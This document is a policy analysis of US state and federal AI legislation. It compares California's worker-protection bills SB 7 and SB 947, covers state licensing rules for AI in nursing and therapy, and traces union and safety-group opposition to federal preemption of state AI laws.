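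Newsom also signed two bills related to frontier safety on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out AI audits required by state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it did not want California to have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

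These two laws regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one, so they do not restore the audit requirement that legislators deleted from SB 53. They do make such a requirement easier to add later, because opponents often ask who would be qualified to do the audits, and California will now have an answer.

Newsom also signed AB 1864 on the same day as the labor package. It requires companies that make synthetic genetic material to verify their customers and screen what they ship, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). It is not a frontier AI provision, because it applies to those companies and not to AI developers. But it is intended to make biological weapons harder to build, and an attack with such a weapon is one of the catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent.

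### What changed between SB 7 and SB 947

Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, wrote both SB 7 and SB 947. The table compares the version of SB 7 that Newsom vetoed (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 7*, 2025) with SB 947, which he signed (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026).

| Clause | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees | Narrower |
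| Notice before use | 30 days for affected workers, plus notice to job applicants and a list of all systems in use | None | Dropped |
| Customer ratings | Could not be a system's only or main input | No limit | Dropped |
| Workers who use their legal rights | Employer may not use a system to profile them, predict their actions or punish them | Employer may not use a system to "predict and take adverse action" | Narrower |
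| Relying only on the system | Banned for discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Banned for discipline and dismissal | Narrower |
| Human review | Examine the output and gather other relevant information, if any | Corroborate the decision, using the system's own data or other information | Mixed |
| Output that nobody can corroborate | No rule | Employer may not use it | Stricter |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of the last 12 months' data | A description of the data | Narrower |
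| Notice after a decision | Must say that a system assisted | Must also say that a person reviewed and corroborated the output | Stricter |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | Employer must show that it complied or did not mainly rely on the system | Stricter |
| Federal exemption | Any federal rule or contract | Only aircraft, defense, security and space work | Stricter |
| Union contracts | May waive the law if they protect workers from algorithmic management | Same | None |
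| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation | Clarified |

Two of the deletions closely match Newsom's veto message. He had complained that SB 7 forced notices on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", and SB 947 does not require notice before use. He had also defended customer ratings as a way to reward good employees, and the new bill does not restrict them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June staff analysis, *SB 947* (2026), links the narrower text to his concerns and describes the deletion on customer ratings as a direct response.

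After June, legislators made further cuts that don't address anything in the quoted passages of the veto message. The June version still protected independent contractors and covered "deactivation", when an app cuts off a driver or courier. It also banned employers from using predictions about workers' behavior in employment decisions and required the human reviewer to investigate independently. The signed law's main rules include none of these provisions, and the reviewer may corroborate a score with the same data that produced it. If a warehouse scanner recorded the wrong times, a worker might gain little from a manager who checks the decision against the scanner's records.

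Uber and Lyft were among the bill's opponents in June, and they benefit most obviously from the removal of its provisions on contractors and deactivation, but showing that they caused the change would require a dated request from one of the companies. The California Chamber of Commerce led a much wider opposition that included grocers, hospitals, farmers, cities and counties. In June the coalition complained that SB 947 had undone many of the concessions in SB 7. After the session the chamber still objected to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

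Labor got something in return for the cuts. SB 7 would have required employers to gather other relevant information but let them dismiss someone even if that information did not support the system's output. SB 947 forbids such dismissals. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to discipline a worker, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not mainly rely on the system. This helps workers, who rarely know how the software reached its result. SB 947 also keeps the waiver for union contracts, which gives unions something to trade in bargaining.

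The narrower text and the threats about 2028 may both have helped win Newsom's signature, and nobody can say with confidence how much each mattered. The two health care vetoes suggest that the text mattered, because he rejected those bills even though the same unions were pressing him on the same day with the same threat.

SB 1047 and SB 53 had gone through the same cycle a year earlier. In both cases the bill's author removed what the governor had singled out in his veto message, made other concessions to business, and got a signature a year after the veto. This cycle explains the alternation without any competition between the camps. SB 1047 reached Newsom in 2024 and SB 7 in 2025, so their replacements also arrived a year apart.

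### Where the bills could have competed

Some of the same legislators work on both worker-protection and AI safety bills. McNerney wrote SB 813 as well as SB 7 and SB 947. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote the auditor registry bill. The Senate's privacy committee approved SB 947 by 7 to 2 in April 2026, and Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026) lists Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, among those in favor. Because so few specialists handle so much AI legislation, one bill could easily take staff time from another.

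There is little sign that competition for legislative time with SB 7, a worker-protection bill, hurt SB 53, an AI safety bill, in the busiest weeks of 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard SB 7 in July (*SB 7*, 2025) and also handled SB 53. Lawmakers amended SB 7 on 2 and 5 September, in the same days that they were cutting down SB 53, and both bills then passed. SB 53 lost its audit requirement that week. Exhausted staff might have defended the requirement less well, but developers' opposition and the memory of the SB 1047 veto are enough to explain its removal.

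A stricter test came on 13 August 2026, when California's appropriations committees ruled on the bills in their "suspense file". The committees place bills that would cost the state money in this file and decide on hundreds of them in one day, usually without giving reasons. Leaders can kill a bill there with little political risk, so any rationing of AI bills should show up in the results.

The committees passed the labor bills, but they also passed both auditor bills and the gene-synthesis bill. The Assembly committee passed SB 947 without amendment, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) passed AB 1883 with changes. At least four other AI measures died in the Assembly committee. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists a bill on health-related digital replicas and a resolution on an AI working group among them. Two others were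 SB 833, McNerney's bill on AI in critical infrastructure, and SB 1106, Christopher Cabaldon's bill on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own.

If labor's package crowded out any safety bill, SB 833 is the most likely one. McNerney wrote both SB 833 and SB 947, and the same committee held the first and passed the second on the same day. An author who could ask for only a few favors may well have used them on the bill the labor federation backed. But the committee passed nine of McNerney's eleven bills that day, including SB 813, so he could advance more than one AI bill. SB 833 was also not clearly a frontier AI bill. As introduced in 2025, it dealt with human oversight of AI that controls infrastructure, a duty that falls more on whoever runs the system than on whoever trained the model.

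Labor's side also lost a bill that day, when the Senate committee held AB 412. Bauer-Kahan had introduced it in 2025 to make developers document the copyrighted works in their training data, a cause popular with creative workers. The decision to hold it suggests that leaders were not simply favoring labor and its allies over everyone else.

Competition for money is harder to check, because state lobbying reports do not divide spending by bill. The sponsors were different organizations, and the labor federation did not draw on Encode's budget to campaign for SB 947. In the 2025 session, the federation both sponsored SB 7 and endorsed SB 53. The opponents overlap more. The state chamber fought SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 947, so a crowded labor agenda might help frontier bills by occupying business lobbyists. That is speculation, but it follows the same logic as the claim that labor bills crowd out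 frontier bills.

Newsom did not appear to be limiting how many technology bills he would sign in 2026. The legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day of its session, according to WilmerHale. Newsom then signed more than a dozen laws to protect children from technology and several on data centers, according to CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026). If he was willing to sign only a limited number of technology laws, children's safety accounted for more of them than labor did. He also left open the possibility of a special session on AI, which would have given legislators more time.

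The unions' own leverage is the resource most likely to be scarce. A federation can warn a governor only a limited number of times that his presidential hopes depend on a bill. California's unions used that threat for limits on workplace AI and are not known to have used it for the audit in SB 53. That choice displaced a frontier AI provision only if the unions would have fought for audits in a year without job bills. They probably would have saved the threat for something else, because an audit would benefit their members little more than it would benefit other Californians.

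### What would count as evidence

California's three sessions provide no clear case of a labor bill displacing a frontier AI bill. They are also a small and unusual sample. One party held large majorities throughout, the same ambitious governor made every final decision, and a few legislators wrote most of the important bills.

A frontier bill that stalled while a job bill advanced would be convincing evidence of crowding out only if the frontier bill had the votes to pass and carried no serious cost. Testimony from the bill's author or a legislative leader that they had to choose between the two bills would be stronger evidence, as would a veto message that cited a new job law as a reason to wait on frontier safety.

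If labor bills crowd out frontier AI bills, then across several states, frontier bills should also fail more often in sessions with a large labor package than in sessions without one. The comparison would have to account for the tendency of legislatures friendly to regulation to receive more bills of both kinds. Illinois is worth including because it enacted an audit requirement in 2026.

If a strong audit bill and a strong job-protection bill passed in the same year, that would count against the idea that worker-protection bills crowd out safety bills. SB 833 could provide a smaller test. If McNerney or another legislator reintroduces it in a session with no big labor package and it dies in the same committee, labor was probably not the obstacle in 2026. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next session will also show how much of the pattern depended on him.

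## Professional licensing rules for AI

Licensed professions have a legal advantage over warehouse and office workers because states already bar most people from doing licensed work. For example, it is illegal to work as a nurse without passing an exam and registering with a state board. Nurses, social workers, doctors and lawyers can therefore ask legislators to extend an old rule to software, which is an easier request than a new limit on how employers manage people. Several states have passed such laws since 2024. Some reserve a professional title for humans, some reserve a task, and others let AI inform a decision but require a licensed person to make it.

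### Titles, tasks and decisions

Oregon's HB 2748 is the simplest title rule. The bill, *Relating to the use of nursing titles* (Oregon Legislature, 2025), bars any "nonhuman entity" from using a list of nursing titles and abbreviations. Travis Nelson, the nurse and Democratic state representative who wrote it, pointed out in *Nurse Title Protections* that existing law kept unqualified people from using the title "nurse" but did not cover technology. A House committee discussed the risk of confusing patients and approved the bill 9 to 0, according to Nieubuurt's *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary* (2025).

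Oregon's nurses also had an economic worry. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reports that a technology company had announced an AI program that could do some of their work for $9 an hour, about a tenth of a nurse's pay. HB 2748 still allows a hospital to use the program, as long as the hospital doesn't give it a nursing title.

California enacted a broader title rule the same year, AB 489, which lets state boards act against chatbots presented as nurses, doctors or psychologists. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, and SEIU California both supported it, according to Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*. Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), who wrote the bill, also counted AI developers among the supporters. Developers had little reason to object, since a chatbot can be just as useful without a doctor's title.

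Rules that limit the tasks AI may perform cost developers more. An Illinois law of August 2025 bans the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative and supporting work. Violators face fines of up to $10,000, according to the state's professional licensing agency (IDFPR, 2025). The law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that do not offer therapy (Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus, *Villivalam law to safeguard residents from use of AI in mental health*, 2025). The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW) campaigned for the law.

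Nevada's AB 406 bans companies from offering AI systems designed to do the work of a mental health professional, and from claiming that a system can do it. It also limits how professionals use AI, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). The state's social workers took credit for leading the campaign. NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada* describes platforms selling "therapy" without credentials or oversight as a risk to the public and to "the integrity of licensed professionals".

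Rules about decisions allow AI to be used. California's SB 1120, which the California Medical Association sponsored in 2024, applies when a health insurer uses AI to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. EMARKETER's *New California laws aim for fair use of healthcare AI* explains that a physician must oversee such decisions. The law was meant to prevent software from refusing care that a patient's own doctor had ordered.

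California's 2026 law on patient care, AB 1979, is more ambitious. The California Nurses Association (CNA), a union, sponsored it, and Bonta was again the author. The early version banned hospitals and clinics from using AI to replace a clinician's professional judgment in tasks such as assessing patients or teaching families about care after discharge. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) shows that legislators softened this twice. In April they changed it to a ban on clinical decisions based solely on an AI system's output. In July they removed that ban too, and hospitals now need only take "reasonable steps" to ensure that clinicians can still exercise their own judgment.

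The signed text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) keeps one firm ban. A facility may not use AI to perform on its own any clinical function that requires a license, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

The nurses' main opponents were employers, but doctors opposed them too. The California Medical Association opposed AB 1979 in April, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026), even though it had sponsored SB 1120. The reason may be that SB 1120 restricts insurers, while AB 1979 also restricts physicians' offices. The medical association was no longer on the list of opponents that the behavioral sciences board published in August. The California Hospital Association ended up neutral, according to its *AB 1979* (2026).

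CNA's companion bill, AB 2575, would have gone further by barring employers from punishing a clinician solely for overriding an AI system or for relying on one. It would also have barred a company that developed or deployed the system from escaping liability by arguing that a nurse should have overridden it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, the day he signed AB 1979.

| Bill | What it reserves or requires | Professional backers | Main opponents | Harm cited | Vote and result |
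|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon HB 2748 (2025) | Nursing titles | Oregon Nurses Association | — | Patients confused about who is treating them | House 53–4; signed |
| Illinois HB 1806 (2025) | Therapy | NASW-Illinois | — | Unqualified chatbots treating vulnerable people, especially children | Unanimous in both chambers; signed |
| Nevada AB 406 (2025) | Mental health care | NASW-Nevada | Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank (after enactment) | "Therapy" without credentials or oversight | Senate 20–1; signed |
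| California AB 1979 (2026) | Clinical functions; a clinician's own judgment | California Nurses Association | Hospitals, health plans, business and technology groups | Errors and bias in AI-assisted care | Assembly 48–15; signed |
| California AB 2575 (2026) | Freedom to override AI | California Nurses Association | Hospitals, health plans, technology groups | Retaliation; blame shifted to staff | Assembly 51–16 on the final text; vetoed |

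### Chatbots and unauthorized practice

Every US state forbids the "unauthorized practice" of law by anyone who isn't a licensed lawyer. In 1999 a federal court in Texas applied this rule to software, finding that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and other documents, amounted to unauthorized practice. The Texas legislature responded within months by exempting such products if they clearly warned users that they were no substitute for a lawyer.

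A New York bill, S7263, would bar a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting the chatbot give "substantive" advice that would count as unauthorized practice if a person gave it (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). Users could sue for their losses, and telling them that the chatbot is not human would be no defense (Perkins Coie, *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*). The bill covers law, medicine, dentistry, psychology, social work and several other professions.

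S7263 has not passed. A Senate committee approved it in March 2026, but LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June and was still pending there in September.

The New York State Bar Association's AI committee, which does not speak for the whole association, backed the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) but objected to covering interior design and land surveying along with medicine. It wanted separate rules for each profession, starting where public health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake. That order would still make law one of the first professions covered.

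Critics think the problem is the word "substantive". Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the bill reaches far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. For example, a tenant who asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit is asking for something between the two.

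The bill also exempts companies, including frontier developers, that only license the underlying technology to someone else. If a tenants' charity built a chatbot on an OpenAI model, the charity would be liable for the chatbot's legal advice and OpenAI would not. OpenAI would probably be liable for ChatGPT, because it runs that service itself.

### How easily these bills pass

Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026) counts 16 AI bills that came out of California's 2026 session, five of them on health care. The bills closest to a frontier law were the pair on AI auditors. By the end of 2025, California, Illinois, Nevada and Oregon had enacted licensing rules for AI, while only California and New York had frontier laws. Illinois became the third state with a frontier law in 2026. These counts include only successful bills, and there may have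 been more licensing bills to begin with, so they do not show that any one licensing bill has better odds than a frontier bill.

The votes are more useful for explaining why some bills pass easily. Stigler argued that a licensing rule meets little resistance when its costs fall on scattered customers and more when they fall on organized ones. Oregon's title rule cost the state nothing and hospitals almost nothing. The Illinois and Nevada laws mainly hurt makers of therapy apps and people who might have used them. Judging by the votes, neither group had much presence in the state capitals. AB 1979, which passed only after the amendments, put duties on hospitals and clinics. By August 2026 it had six listed supporters and 28 listed opponents, including Kaiser Permanente, the medical-records company Epic and about a dozen local business groups.

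Frontier AI bills can also pass by wide margins, as SB 53 did in the California Senate, but their costs fall on a few rich companies that have strong reasons to lobby against them.

### Does a license protect the public?

The professions defend these laws by arguing that licensing protects patients and clients. Economists have tested that claim for human workers, with mixed results.

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) examines occupations that only some states license. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. On average, it reduced the combined value an occupation creates for its workers and customers by about 12 percent. Customers valued licensed workers more, which offset roughly 80 percent of the price increase. Workers bore about 70 percent of the loss, because higher pay made up for only about 60 percent of the cost of the required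 training. The study provides little direct evidence about doctors or lawyers, whom every state licenses.

In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied more than a million requests on an online platform for home services such as plumbing and painting. The platform displayed a worker's license only after verifying it, so the researchers could see whether customers' choices changed when it appeared. Customers responded much more to prices and reviews than to licenses. In states and trades with stricter licensing, fewer workers competed and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied. Reviews are a poor test of hidden dangers, though, since a customer may leave a good review long before faulty wiring causes a fire.

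Evidence from midwifery is more favorable to the professions. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), by Anderson, Brown and colleagues, compared American states and cities that adopted midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940. It found that requiring a license reduced deaths among mothers by about 6 to 7 percent. The gains for infants were smaller and less certain. Many midwives of that period had no formal training, so a basic requirement could do a lot of good.

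Together, these studies favor licensing where a mistake can kill and the customer cannot judge the work beforehand. They support rules on clinical care more strongly than rules on interior design, and they fit fairly well with the New York lawyers' proposal to begin with the most dangerous fields. But none of the studies compared a licensed person with software or with no help at all.

The realistic alternative to AI therapy is often no help at all. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state may be denying residents a safe and effective treatment. There is some evidence for this from a 2025 trial at Dartmouth, in which Heinz and colleagues gave some of 210 adults access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put the rest on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average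 for those using Therabot, much more than for those on the waiting list. Clinicians monitored the conversations, which they probably would not do for a cheap commercial app.

Critics of licensing also suspect that professions write the rules for their own benefit. In the best-known US example, North Carolina's dental board, on which practicing dentists held most of the seats, ordered non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, and in 2015 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the board from antitrust law. The same motive is visible in the AI cases. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) presents the law as protection for therapists' jobs as well as for patients. *Governor Pritzker Signs Groundbreaking HB1806* (2025), from the social workers' association NASW-Illinois, uses the victory to recruit, asking readers to join so that the association can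 push for laws that support "the profession".

Protection from AI may benefit current professionals more than ordinary licensing does. Kleiner and Soltas found that licensed workers gave up more for their training than they gained in higher pay. A ban on AI therapy requires no new training from therapists, so they keep the whole benefit of less competition.

The professions reply that licensing makes someone accountable. A nurse who harms a patient can lose her license, but a chatbot has no license to revoke. Nurses also present themselves as a check on AI. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, CNA president Sandy Reding describes nurses catching errors every day before they reach the bedside.

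That argument is only partly convincing. In a statement supporting AB 1979, Bonta cites a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73 to 62 percent when they worked with a systematically biased AI model, and concedes that keeping a human in the loop does not solve every problem. If clinicians tend to follow bad advice, preserving their right to reject it will not be enough. AB 2575, which Newsom vetoed, would have addressed one reason they might hesitate to reject it, the fear of punishment.

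I think the public-safety case is strong for title rules, because they impose little burden and prevent a real deception. The case is reasonable for AB 1979 and weakest for a broad ban on AI therapy, since human review might catch many of the same dangers while letting more people get help.

### Looking for frontier provisions

Whatever their merits for patients, none of these laws contains any of the seven provisions set out at the start that could make them matter to frontier safety, although several have provisions similar in form.

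| Frontier provision | Closest licensing clause | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | AB 1979: "reasonable steps" to preserve clinicians' judgment | Nobody has to write or publish a plan |
| Incident reporting | Illinois: the licensing agency can investigate violations | Developers have nothing to report |
| Outside audit | SB 1120: state regulators may inspect insurers' AI tools | Covers insurance decisions, not dangerous capabilities |
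| Whistleblower protection | AB 2575 (vetoed): no punishment for overriding AI | Covers care of a patient, not warnings about a developer |
| Testing or approval before release | None | AI has no exam it could take |
| Penalties or liability | Illinois fines; lawsuits under New York's S7263 | Aimed at harm to individuals |
| Power to halt a release | AB 1979: licensing boards may seek a court order | Stops one facility's use, not a model's release |

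The empty row is a little surprising, because a professional license is a form of approval before practice. A state could in principle require a medical AI system to pass tests before it treated anyone. These laws instead reserve the work for people, so they create no group of examiners that a law on frontier AI could later use.

AB 2575 came closest to reaching frontier developers. Its liability clause covered companies that developed a clinical AI system as well as those that deployed it, so a frontier developer selling such a system could have been a defendant. But the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) removed only one defense, and companies could still have defended themselves by showing that they had taken reasonable precautions. The bill would have given developers a reason to test their medical products, but much less reason to test whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

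Medical licensing doesn't cover the help a chatbot could give someone making a biological weapon, even though that help would draw on knowledge similar to that used in medical advice. It covers diagnosing and treating patients, and a biologist needs no medical license to explain how to grow a virus. Some states license laboratory staff, but for running tests on patients' samples. Writing malicious software doesn't require a professional license either. A chatbot could fully comply with S7263 by refusing to recommend an antibiotic and still give a would-be terrorist expert help. California's 2026 gene-synthesis law, which requires companies to screen the genetic material they ship, does far more to address the danger of biological weapons.

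Licensing rules might produce some technology that is useful for AI safety. A company that has to stop its chatbot from giving medical advice needs software that recognizes such requests, and it could adapt that software to block requests about weapons. But the largest developers already build such filters, so a licensing law would probably add little.

Most of these laws also leave out general-purpose models. Nevada's ban covers systems designed for mental health care, and AB 1979 extends privacy rules to health chatbots only if a company markets them for health services. A crude therapy app running on a small model can therefore break Nevada's law, while a far more capable model that was not built or sold as a therapist may fall outside it, even if thousands of people confide in it. Frontier laws instead use computing power or revenue to decide whom they cover.

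### Effects on frontier bills

Licensing laws could still affect frontier bills by crowding them out of the legislative agenda. This is plausible in Nevada, where the legislature meets in regular session for only 120 days every other year. The Nevada Independent reports that lawmakers adopted AB 406 and a few other AI measures in 2025 while broader proposals did not advance. Crowding out could explain this, but so could a lack of votes for the broader proposals from the start.

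In California, Newsom signed SB 1120 on the same weekend in September 2024 that he vetoed SB 1047. The new insurance law gave him another example, among many, for his argument that he was already dealing with known risks from AI. In Illinois, by contrast, legislators passed the therapy law unanimously in 2025 and a frontier law with an outside audit the next year, so the therapy law evidently did not exhaust their interest in AI.

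The professions have not visibly used their influence on either side of the frontier AI debate. CNA was not among the named labor supporters of SB 1047 or SB 53, although the state labor federation, which endorsed both, also supported AB 1979. SEIU California supported both frontier bills and the title rule in AB 489, but it did not make its support for either cause conditional on the other. Licensing rules may still contribute to safety indirectly by slowing the adoption of AI, which some people regard as a safety benefit in itself.

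## Labor, creators and safety groups against federal preemption

Unions and safety groups have cooperated more closely to oppose federal bills than to support any state bill. The bills they fought contain *preemption* clauses, under which federal law would override state laws on the same subject. States have passed AI laws on actors' voices, nurses' titles and catastrophic risk, and one broad clause could void them all. Each group that won one of those laws has a reason to fight the clause, even if it doesn't care about the other laws.

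Stopping a bill also takes less agreement than passing one. A teachers' union and an AI safety group only have to agree to oppose preemption, but to write a federal law together they would have to decide whose demands to include and which to drop when votes run short.

A bill's sponsor can weaken such an alliance by exempting the laws that some members care about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers put 9 points of political pressure behind a ban on state AI laws. Unions put 4 points against it, performers 3, children's groups 3 and frontier-safety groups 2, so the ban fails by 12 to 9. If the sponsor exempts laws on performers' voices and on children, the developers' pressure falls to 8, but the opposition falls to 6 and the ban passes. Now suppose the exemption covers only laws that aren't too burdensome, and the exempted groups expect to lose half their cases in court. They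 then put 3 points against the ban, and it fails by 9 to 8. Something similar happened in the Senate in 2025.

### The moratorium of 2025

Republican leaders put preemption into a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House passed by 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025. One clause would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without creating federal safety duties to replace them. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

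The AFL-CIO's *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI* called the House clause "particularly reckless". The federation and 32 other labor organizations then wrote to the Senate on 18 June (AFL-CIO, 2025). Transport workers feared vehicles with no human in charge, nurses objected to secret algorithms that set their schedules and patient assignments, and writers and performers objected to the theft of their work and likenesses. Several construction unions, including the electricians' union, also signed, although their members build data centers.

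The signers argued that nobody could predict what AI systems would be able to do over the next ten years. That is as good a reason to protect laws on frontier AI as laws on jobs, though the signers did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

State officials argued instead that Congress was taking away their power to protect residents. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop the ban. Safety groups opposed it, and so did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considered a ten-year ban too blunt.

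The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where music is a major industry. The moratorium threatened the state's 2024 ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice, name and image from unauthorized AI imitation. Record companies and musicians were on the same side, since a cloned voice can take sales from a label and work from a singer.

On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The AFL-CIO's director of government affairs, Calemine (2025), told senators the next day that the new text was "dangerously worse" in one way, because companies could use the burden test to escape even long-standing common law, which covers harms such as fraud and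 negligence.

Blackburn abandoned the deal that same day, saying its wording did not protect the people who needed protection most. She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate adopted it by 99 to 1 on 1 July. The margin exaggerates how many senators firmly objected to the ban. Once Blackburn left, Cruz no longer had a deal to defend, and he too voted for the amendment.

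Blackburn is one of the few legislators who visibly changed position during one of these fights. Tennessee's music business, which includes employers as well as union members, is a likelier influence on her than the AFL-CIO. The timing of her change fits the AFL-CIO's letter, but a conservative Republican had little reason to follow the federation, and she cited children, creators and conservatives as her reasons. Unions had more influence with Democrats, most of whom opposed the whole budget bill anyway.

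The vote mattered a great deal for frontier AI laws because California, New York and Illinois had not yet enacted theirs, and a state that took the broadband money under the moratorium could not have enforced one. Musicians defending a law that protected voices therefore also helped states stay free to regulate catastrophic AI risks.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025 with the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In a letter to House members on 20 November, the AFL-CIO (2025) cited the 99 to 1 vote and a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. The federation's argument was closer to the safety groups' than it had been in the June letter, but it still did not ask for any particular frontier provision.

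Republican leaders left preemption out of the defense bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it judged too burdensome. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts to block them.

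### The White House framework and the April letter

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for a national AI law. States would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the administration considers "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but would keep general laws on fraud, consumers and children, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. There is a serious argument for this, since people in all fifty states use a model trained in one of them, and federal agencies can test for some dangers, such as help with nuclear weapons, that a state agency could not.

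The outline also offered performers a federal law against unauthorized digital replicas. It left out workplace safety and discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). SAG-AFTRA, which was negotiating a contract at the time, declined to comment. Other union leaders criticized preemption and faster permits for data centers.

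Unions have few substitutes for state law. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), pointed out in the same article that only about 10 percent of American workers have a union, so contracts cannot protect the rest. In Semafor's *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said that unions would try to influence state and local AI legislation. Preemption would keep them from winning AI laws in the legislatures where they have had the most success.

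The worker-focused letter to Congress that April comes closest to a joint platform of unions and safety groups. Forty organizations delivered it, and by 7 May the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, had also joined. The groups wrote that federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling". The text published by the Economic Policy Institute also cites a poll in which 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted to keep existing AI security rules. The groups did not ask for audits, incident reports or any other provision specific to frontier AI.

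Safety groups thus signed a letter about labor's demands, while no union signed ARI's September letter. Safety groups also stood to gain from the labor letter, because the only specific demand the two letters share is that states remain free to regulate AI, which protects state laws on frontier AI as well as labor laws.

### An audit bill that unions opposed

The alliance faced a harder choice in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft combined federal preemption of state AI laws with demanding requirements for frontier AI.

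Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents and submit to outside audits. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), each would also have to hire an independent verification organization to keep checking whether its precautions were good enough. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license these organizations. The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, and protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

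In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, and the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also found that all three laws could be preempted. The draft would therefore probably override the Illinois law, although the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) says it would not.

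On paper, most unions had less to lose than the safety groups. The sponsors promised to preserve state laws on the use of AI and general labor, civil-rights and copyright law, so a law like SB 947 would probably have survived. Creative workers had a more direct stake, because the draft would have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which can help artists find out whether a company used their work.

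The draft would also have set up a research hub to measure AI's effects on employment. The table of contents in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) lists a study of help for displaced workers and a report on policy options. These clauses would have produced information but given workers no money or new rights.

Weingarten and Sara Nelson, who heads a flight attendants' union, answered with a "Hard no", echoing the AFL-CIO. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, they objected that the bill would block responsible state laws and give free rein to untrustworthy billionaires. They mentioned neither the audits nor the exemption for labor law.

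They may have doubted that the exemption would hold. Suppose a state requires companies to test hiring software for bias before selling it. A judge could treat that as a rule about use, which the exemption would protect, or as a rule about development, which would be preempted. Many union members also remember earlier bargains of this kind. *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (Perriello, 2026) compared preemption to the 1990s trade agreement that many workers blame for lost factory jobs. Perriello, who was running for Congress, reported that voters asked about AI at every event in the first week of the campaign.

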